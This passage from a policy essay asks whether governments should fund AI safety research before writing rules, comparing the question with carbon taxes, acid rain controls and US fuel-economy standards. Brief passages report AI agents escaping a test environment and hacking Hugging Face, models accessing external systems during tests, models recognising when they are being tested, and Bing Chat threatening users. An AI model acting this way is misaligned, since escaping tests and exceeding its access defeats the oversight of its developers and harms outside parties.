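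In this model, public research that halved the cost of safety for both companies would also raise final safety from 0.50 to 1.00 without any rule, the same level as with the two floors. Safety rises because customers in the model pay for it. Real customers may well pay more for a reliable medical tool, but they have less reason to pay more for an AI system that is less likely to cause a catastrophe, since each would be only one of many victims.

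### Evidence from climate policy

Climate policy is the comparison with the best data. A government that wants lower emissions can pay for research into clean energy, tax carbon or do both. High energy prices can also encourage research. During the 1970s energy crisis, for example, inventors filed many more patents for renewable energy.

Popp asked whether research subsidies could substitute for stricter emissions policies. He observed that politicians like such subsidies because they give "political cover" without the cost of regulation. He tested the subsidies in a 350-year model of the world economy and climate.

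The subsidies greatly increased climate-friendly research but had little effect on the climate. They corrected the spillover problem, but companies could still emit carbon for free and so had no additional reason to adopt the new technology. Policies that acted on emissions directly, such as a carbon tax, did much more for the climate and economic welfare. Subsidies still helped alongside a tax. In an earlier version of the model, adding them to the best carbon tax increased its welfare gains by 7%.

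Popp also warns that energy research competes with other research for highly trained people, so excessive subsidies could do more harm than good. AI safety has a similar shortage of trained researchers, so a new interpretability grant may fund someone who would otherwise have designed evaluations.

Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, compared six ways to cut emissions from American power stations. They ranked them roughly as follows, from the cheapest way of reaching a given target to the most expensive:

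1. a price on emissions
2. a performance standard for emissions
3. a tax on power from fossil fuels
4. a required share of renewable power
5. a subsidy for renewable power
6. a subsidy for research.

Resources' *What's the Best Way to Promote Green Power?*, a summary for general readers, calls the research subsidy "by far the most costly single policy". A government that relies on it must wait for new technology to become cheap before most emissions fall. Meanwhile, it gives up cheap reductions already available, such as burning gas instead of coal. The AI equivalent would be to postpone incident reporting and whistleblower protections until interpretability improves.

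The best combination of policies cost significantly less than any single policy, although the price on emissions still produced most of the reduction. Fischer and Newell conclude that if even a modest price is politically impossible, the other policies on the list are better alternatives than a research subsidy. By the same reasoning, a government that cannot pass a licensing law for frontier AI should consider a weaker binding rule before it relies on research alone.

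Their ranking applies to gradual improvements in existing technology over the near and medium term. They expect research policy to matter more where deep reductions require a breakthrough. AI may be closer to that case, since reliably detecting deception by a model may well require a breakthrough. A rule that makes developers use the best available method cannot guarantee that the method is good enough.

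### Where the comparison with climate policy fails

A power company gains little from cleaner technology unless it has to pay for its emissions, while an AI developer can often sell a more reliable model at a higher price. Popp's result is therefore probably too pessimistic about research into everyday reliability. It applies better to research on catastrophic risks, because most of the benefit of that research goes to people who are not the developer's customers.

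A more serious difference is that AI has no agreed unit of harm to tax. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, and officials can calculate emissions from the fuel burned. They can also count the computing operations used to train a model, as the EU and California do, but two models trained with the same number of operations may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A tax on computing power would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one, and could leave developers with less to spend on safety.

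A government could instead make developers pay for harm after it happens, but this would encourage caution only if they could afford to pay. In 2025 Trout judged that the largest technology companies could cover a liability of $20 billion but that many AI start-ups might not be able to. No company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale modelled by Gan.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks. The premium would put a price on risk, and an insurer that covered several developers would have good reason to fund safety research, because the insurer would benefit no matter which of them used the results. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from such a requirement. The insurer would have to estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened, as would verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

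## The case for research first and the charge of delay

Few people who want research to come before rules say that it should replace them for good. Most say that rules written now would be worse than rules written later, when researchers know more. Their argument has four premises:

- nobody yet understands the risks of frontier AI well
- rules written too early would put the wrong measures into law
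- research will reduce the uncertainty soon enough
- waiting costs little in the meantime.

Critics reply that industries have often used this argument to delay regulation. Two US cases from recent decades are old enough to judge. The government funded a large research programme on acid rain, and later one on the fuel economy of cars, while the rules in question stayed unwritten or unchanged.

### How well anyone understands the risks

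AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that fail or do harm, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy, so people on either side can cite them.

The evidence is much better for some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their review covers work published before December 2025, so it does not include the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. That incident was far from a permanent loss of control, but it happened outside the laboratory.

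*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks, because major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good. That standard is sensible for a measure like a ban on releasing certain models, which would deprive people of useful products if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

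Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the disaster on its tenth in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. But damage to seals on earlier flights had given the shuttle programme specific evidence of danger, so the example supports acting on early warnings but not acting without them.

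### Whether early rules would lock in the wrong measures

The EU and California use the number of computing operations in training as one test of which models their laws cover. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model's results by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A threshold that seemed sensible when legislators chose it may therefore miss dangerous models a few years later. Amending a law takes time, and companies that have built their compliance around the old measure may resist a new one.

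Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, but argue that the harm from a mistake depends on what the rule requires. A badly chosen threshold could keep a harmless model off the market if the law bans the release of every model above it, but will only make some companies fill in unnecessary forms if the law requires developers to register such models.

But even a reporting duty can be hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a law on cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. Supporters of research first could say that Congress acted before it knew what it wanted. But if a definition takes four years to settle, a government that wants one by 2030 should start now.

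A regulator could update the measures more quickly than a legislature. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a regulator would be open to influence from the companies with the most technical expertise. Public consultation on each change would help prevent this, though it would slow the changes.

A premature law can also leave a country with too few rules. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 would have Congress preempt state laws on frontier safety and build up federal testing. If the preemption took effect before the tests were ready, the state duties would end with no working federal duties to replace them. The concern about acting too early therefore applies to this kind of law as well.

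### Whether research will give answers in time

The 2024 paper by Bommasani and co-authors sets four milestones for researchers and policymakers:

1. a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm
2. research on the marginal risk of AI in each case, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists
3. a taxonomy of possible policies
4. a blueprint that matches policies to different conditions in society.

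A plan like this is better than a general call for more research because it gives people something to work towards. Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. They note that a database called the AI Risk Repository had classified the risks before the paper came out. If that did not meet the first milestone, they cannot see what would. A government that tied its rules to these milestones could always say that it had not reached them.

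Casper and colleagues also argue that the evidence available to governments is biased, so collecting more of it may not correct the bias. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. Openly hostile statements about a group of people are fairly easy to find in a model's answers, but subtle bias in how it describes them is much harder to detect. A review of safety benchmarks found that many mostly measured models' general capabilities.

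Money may also influence research. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found that most of the academic computer scientists it examined had worked for a large technology company or received funding from one. They also criticise the 2024 paper for not disclosing the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what these were.

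The authors should have disclosed these interests, but the omission does not make their argument wrong. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later contributed to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that preceded California's SB 53 and recommended more disclosure by developers. Public funding is also one of the best remedies for dependence on company money.

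Some uncertainty will remain however much governments spend on research. Models now recognise more often when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues add that no testing before release can anticipate every future failure. Research may therefore have to improve quickly just to keep the uncertainty from growing.

### What waiting costs

Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argues that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks of AI. In the meantime, existing law still applies and people benefit from new products. If the serious dangers are still years away, a short delay does little damage.

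A simplified example with invented numbers shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a rule passed today has a 60% chance of using a good measure and preventing $2 billion of harm a year, after its costs. It has a 40% chance of using a wrong measure, in which case it prevents nothing and wastes $3 billion before legislators repeal it. Research will eventually show whether the measure is good.

Each year of waiting costs 0.6 × $2 billion = $1.2 billion in expected harm. Waiting avoids 0.4 × $3 billion = $1.2 billion in expected waste. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the research takes less than a year.

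Now suppose the rule is a reporting duty that would waste only $0.6 billion if it were wrong and prevent $0.5 billion of harm a year if it were right. Waiting saves an expected $0.24 billion and costs an expected $0.3 billion a year, so it is worthwhile only if the research finishes in less than ten months. Projects in DARPA's AI Forge programme last up to a year, and many academic grants last several years.

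In the example, the harm is steady and measurable in dollars. A single catastrophe could do far more harm than any badly designed rule. For the worst risks, the premise that waiting does little harm is therefore the weakest of the four, unless there is good reason to believe those risks are still distant.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process regulation, which would help supply the missing knowledge.

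They propose 15 measures. One is a government institute that studies risks and evaluates systems. Most of the others are duties on developers:

- registering frontier models with the government, including models for internal use only
- documenting each model's intended uses, scale and computing resources
- assessing its risks and having an independent party do the same
- recording security measures and any procedure for shutting it down
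- monitoring its effects after release and reporting serious incidents.

The government would receive the full documents, and the public would receive a redacted version. None of these duties would prevent a developer from building or releasing a model.

Unless companies are required to keep written records, they have a reason to avoid them. Lawyers commonly advise firms to be careful about what engineers put in writing, since an email about a possible defect can help the other side win a lawsuit. If a developer took this advice, both it and everyone else would know less about its risks. Casper and colleagues want to make the records compulsory and let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. A developer that had done much less than its competitors would then be in a weak position in court, which should encourage all developers to do more.

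Casper and colleagues also checked seven jurisdictions to see which of the 15 measures each had adopted by February 2025. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine. The US, the UK and Canada had each fully adopted only the institute, the one measure on the list that consists of public research and places no duty on developers. Several American states have since required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

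One objection is that the duties would be a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. Another objection is that reports would lead to stricter rules later, to which they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. The second reply is partly right, but officials can also misread a report or overreact to it.

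A more serious limitation is that process rules mostly reveal what developers already know. A regulator would learn which tests a company ran and what it found, but not how to detect deception that all existing methods miss. Governments would still have to fund research on that problem. They would also need staff to read the reports, since a regulator with ten employees could easily receive more documents than it could use.

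Bommasani and Casper disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (July 2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that policy must also "facilitate the generation of" scientific evidence. They want policymakers to look for ways to speed up the production of evidence where experts disagree about a risk. Bommasani told Stanford HAI, in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, that the idea of using evidence is easy to accept but the specifics are not, especially as evidence-based policy has failed in other fields. Both groups could support a duty to report incidents today, though they would probably disagree about a licensing law.

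### People who distrust regulation itself

Some opponents of AI rules do not need the research-first argument. They expect regulators to slow useful products, protect large companies from competition and seldom give up powers. Vance argued along these lines in his Paris speech. More interpretability research would not answer these objections, because they concern how governments behave.

Distrust of regulators is a respectable position with plenty of examples behind it, but it is different from a request for better evidence. Someone who wants research first should be able to name a finding that would justify a rule, while someone who distrusts regulators may have none in mind. The newsletter Transformer described a similar ambiguity in the debate over SB 1047, where many people calling for evidence-based policy were already sceptical that AI could cause a catastrophe.

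In June 2026, the US had no frontier AI statute, yet officials forced one model off the market and delayed another without a published standard or a clear way to appeal. This poses a problem for opponents of regulation, because a law that set out when the government could intervene might have given the developers more freedom. It might also have led officials to intervene more often.

### Developers that ask for rules

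Casper and colleagues describe a strategy that industries have used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies funded biased science, emphasised doubt and said it was too early to act. The paper prints three similar-sounding statements with the topic removed, one each from the debates on tobacco, climate and AI. But even if a call for more evidence was mistaken in the tobacco debate, it can be right in another, so the similarity is only a reason to look closely at who is speaking and what they want.

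The largest AI developers do not fit this pattern well. In June 2026 OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law that would make evaluations by CAISI compulsory. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this request with the usual assumption that companies want fewer regulations. In September Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory national rules before it adjourned, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support, and wrote that "the greater risk now is waiting too long".

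OpenAI's case for mandatory national safety rules is nearly the reverse of the research-first argument. The company knows its own models better than any outside researcher does, and its view changed after a recent jump in capabilities. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also mentions incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers accessed external systems during tests.

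But OpenAI wants rules that suit it. Under its June plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a single national law would replace the state laws on frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the plan defines safety narrowly, as protection against catastrophic risks, and leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Lehane answers that the rules should cover only the few well-resourced frontier laboratories.

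AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* considers a more cynical explanation, that industry leaders stress the dangers to look like the only people able to manage them. Governments might then rely on the companies for advice about how to regulate them, whether or not the leaders are sincere. Developers may also support a rule and still try to control how officials measure compliance with it, so the suspicion that industry always prefers research to rules is too simple for AI.

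### Acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides turn into acids in the air. In the US, most of the sulphur dioxide came from coal-burning power stations. In 1980 Congress authorised a federal programme, known as NAPAP, to coordinate research on acid rain and report back its findings (National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (2011)). NAPAP spent more than $500 million over the next ten years.

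Much of what legislators needed to know was available early. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that cutting emissions would reduce acid rain in the eastern US roughly in proportion to the cut. That year members of the House introduced a bill to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons a year. The Reagan administration opposed new controls, and in January 1984 the president proposed doubling research funding. No acid rain bill became law for the rest of the decade.

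This is a better example of research in place of a rule than anything at the Paris summit, because a bill existed and the president offered research while opposing controls. But the bill faced other obstacles. Coal-producing states feared losing jobs, and Robert Byrd of West Virginia led the Senate Democrats until 1989.

NAPAP's scientists found that acid rain had damaged red spruce trees at high altitudes, and lakes and streams in sensitive areas such as the Adirondack Mountains. They found no general decline of American forests or widespread damage to crops. Other scientists protested that the summary of a 1987 interim assessment played down the harm, and the programme's research director, J. Laurence Kulp, resigned soon afterwards. In *Acid Rain*, Kulp later called the bills before Congress a "crash effort" that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

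Congress passed controls on power companies' sulphur dioxide emissions in October 1990 as Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments, which became law the following month. As *A New Standard of Performance* (Burtraw and Swift, 1996) explains, the law set a national cap on these emissions and gave the companies allowances for specific amounts. A company that could reduce its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not. The first phase began in 1995.

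Judging by the dates, research seems to have played a smaller role in Title IV than the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) later suggested. NAPAP wrote that research in the 1980s by the programme and others "culminated in" Title IV. But the law aimed to cut emissions by 10 million tons, the same figure as in the 1983 bill. NAPAP's *1990 Integrated Assessment report*, which drew on 27 scientific reports and compared the costs of different controls, did not appear in final form until after the law had passed. Politics had changed more than the science. President George H. W. Bush supported controls, and Byrd had been replaced by George Mitchell of Maine, a state that suffered from other states' pollution.

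The delay did have one advantage. The 1983 bill would have made the 50 largest polluters install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. The 1990 law let companies choose their own method, and many bought coal with less sulphur. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2010), which campaigned for the law's emissions trading system, the power industry had predicted costs of up to $4.5 billion a year. The White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health* later put the cost at a fraction of earlier predictions. Supporters of research first can fairly say that an early law would have committed the industry to a worse method. But economists had proposed emissions trading long before 1980, so legislators did not need NAPAP's research to learn of it.

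Waiting allowed a large amount of extra pollution. Power stations emitted about 16 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year in the late 1980s and about 12 million in 1995. If Congress had passed a similar law in 1983 and it had taken as long to start, the first reductions would have come seven years sooner and prevented roughly 28 million tons of emissions, at 4 million tons a year.

Sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in. The economists Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated in 2005 that by 2010 the programme's annual benefits would be about 40 times its costs, mainly because fewer people would die from these particles. The debate during the 1980s had been mostly about lakes and forests, so even after a decade of research, the largest benefit of controls was mostly missing from it.

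### The car that would go 80 miles on a gallon

Congress introduced fuel economy standards for cars in 1975, after an oil crisis. By 1990 each manufacturer's new cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon. That September, a bill to raise the standard by 40% over about a decade failed in the Senate, where 57 members voted to end debate and 60 were needed.

Three years later President Clinton and the three big American carmakers, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. GAO's *Cooperative Research* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, lists its three goals: to make American manufacturing more competitive, to use new research in ordinary cars where it made commercial sense, and to develop a family car with up to three times the usual fuel economy, or about 80 mpg, by 2004. GAO's *Research and Development* (2002) describes it as a $1.2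 billion partnership.

ACCESS Magazine reports that the companies wanted government money, access to federal laboratories and a better relationship with the government, and hoped that the results would replace government mandates. The programme also gave them a reason to resist a rule in California and two other states that required some cars to produce no emissions. This is direct evidence that an industry saw research as an alternative to regulation.

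By 2000 each company had shown a working prototype of a diesel-electric hybrid that achieved between 70 and 80 mpg. But the prototypes were expensive, and their diesel engines would have had difficulty meeting new limits on air pollution. None went into production. The Bush administration ended the partnership in 2002 and started another, FreedomCAR, to develop hydrogen fuel cells, which were even further from the market.

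The Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* observes that people concentrated on the 80 mpg goal because it was the only one of the three that was easy to measure. Improving ordinary cars, another of the goals, would have saved fuel sooner. Common Dreams' *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles Is Corporate Welfare* (2000), an opinion article, called the programme an unnecessary corporate giveaway. That is too harsh on the engineers, who showed that such a car was possible, but it is a fairer criticism of a government that paid for prototypes without requiring anyone to sell them. Toyota and Honda, which were not members, were selling hybrid cars in America by 2000, while Ford did not sell one until 2004.

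Meanwhile the standard for cars remained at 27.5 mpg until 2010. From late 1995 to 2001 Congress included a clause in its annual budget laws that prevented the Transportation Department from raising it. Congress had been unwilling to pass a stricter standard before the partnership existed and could have blocked one without it, so the partnership was not the only obstacle.

The research had little visible influence on the rule that eventually followed. In 2007 Congress required new cars and light trucks together to average at least 35 mpg by 2020, less than half of what the prototypes had achieved. High oil prices and concern about the climate influenced Congress more.

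A rough calculation shows how much extra fuel cars burned because of the delay. A car driven 12,000 miles a year uses about 436 gallons at 27.5 mpg and 343 gallons at 35 mpg, a difference of 93 gallons a year, or about 1,300 over 14 years. Americans bought around 8 million cars a year in the late 1990s, so each year's new cars used some 10 billion gallons more over 14 years at the old standard than they would have at 35 mpg. The true figure would be lower, because people drive more when fuel costs less per mile and some buyers would have chosen a truck instead.

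The history of fuel economy rules also supports the warning about locking in the wrong measure. The 1975 law allowed a separate, weaker standard for light trucks, which were then mostly work vehicles. Manufacturers later sold millions of sport utility vehicles that counted as trucks, and the average fuel economy of all new vehicles fell. But the freeze made the problem worse, because it also prevented officials from strengthening the truck standard.

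### What the two cases can tell us about AI

| | Acid rain | Fuel economy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the research programme to a stricter law | 10 years | 14 years | Unknown |
| What officials could measure | Tons of sulphur dioxide | Miles per gallon | Computing power, but not overall risk |
| Who could study the problem | Anyone who could sample air and water | Anyone who could test a car | Mostly the developers, for closed models |
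| How long the damage lasts | Decades in some lakes; deaths are permanent | As long as the cars stay on the road, and longer for the climate | From hours to permanent, depending on the harm |

In both cases officials had a measure that would still be useful after a long delay. Dangerous AI capabilities have no equivalent measure yet, so the research-first argument is stronger for AI in this respect.

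The argument is weaker for AI on access, because researchers need the developer's permission to study a closed frontier model, whereas scientists could test a lake without a power company's permission. A rule that gives researchers access may therefore have to come before the research. Casper and colleagues' proposal is well suited to this problem.

The pace of AI also makes a long research programme much riskier. Power stations last for decades, so the findings of 1983 still applied when Congress acted in 1990. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. By September, according to Lehane, OpenAI's agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The two claims are not quite comparable, but a study of the agents described in February would already have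 been out of date by the autumn, and a ten-year programme like NAPAP would be far too slow.

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on how a developer releases a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily. A government could reasonably wait longer for evidence about models that run on a company's own computers than about open-weight ones. However, withdrawing a model does not undo a cyberattack already carried out with it, and Lehane expects open models increasingly to approach today's frontier.

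Governments could also make developers wait for the research. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next frontier model by six weeks, to January 2027. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. Testers can do useful work in 90 days, especially with a developer's help, but most interpretability projects take much longer.
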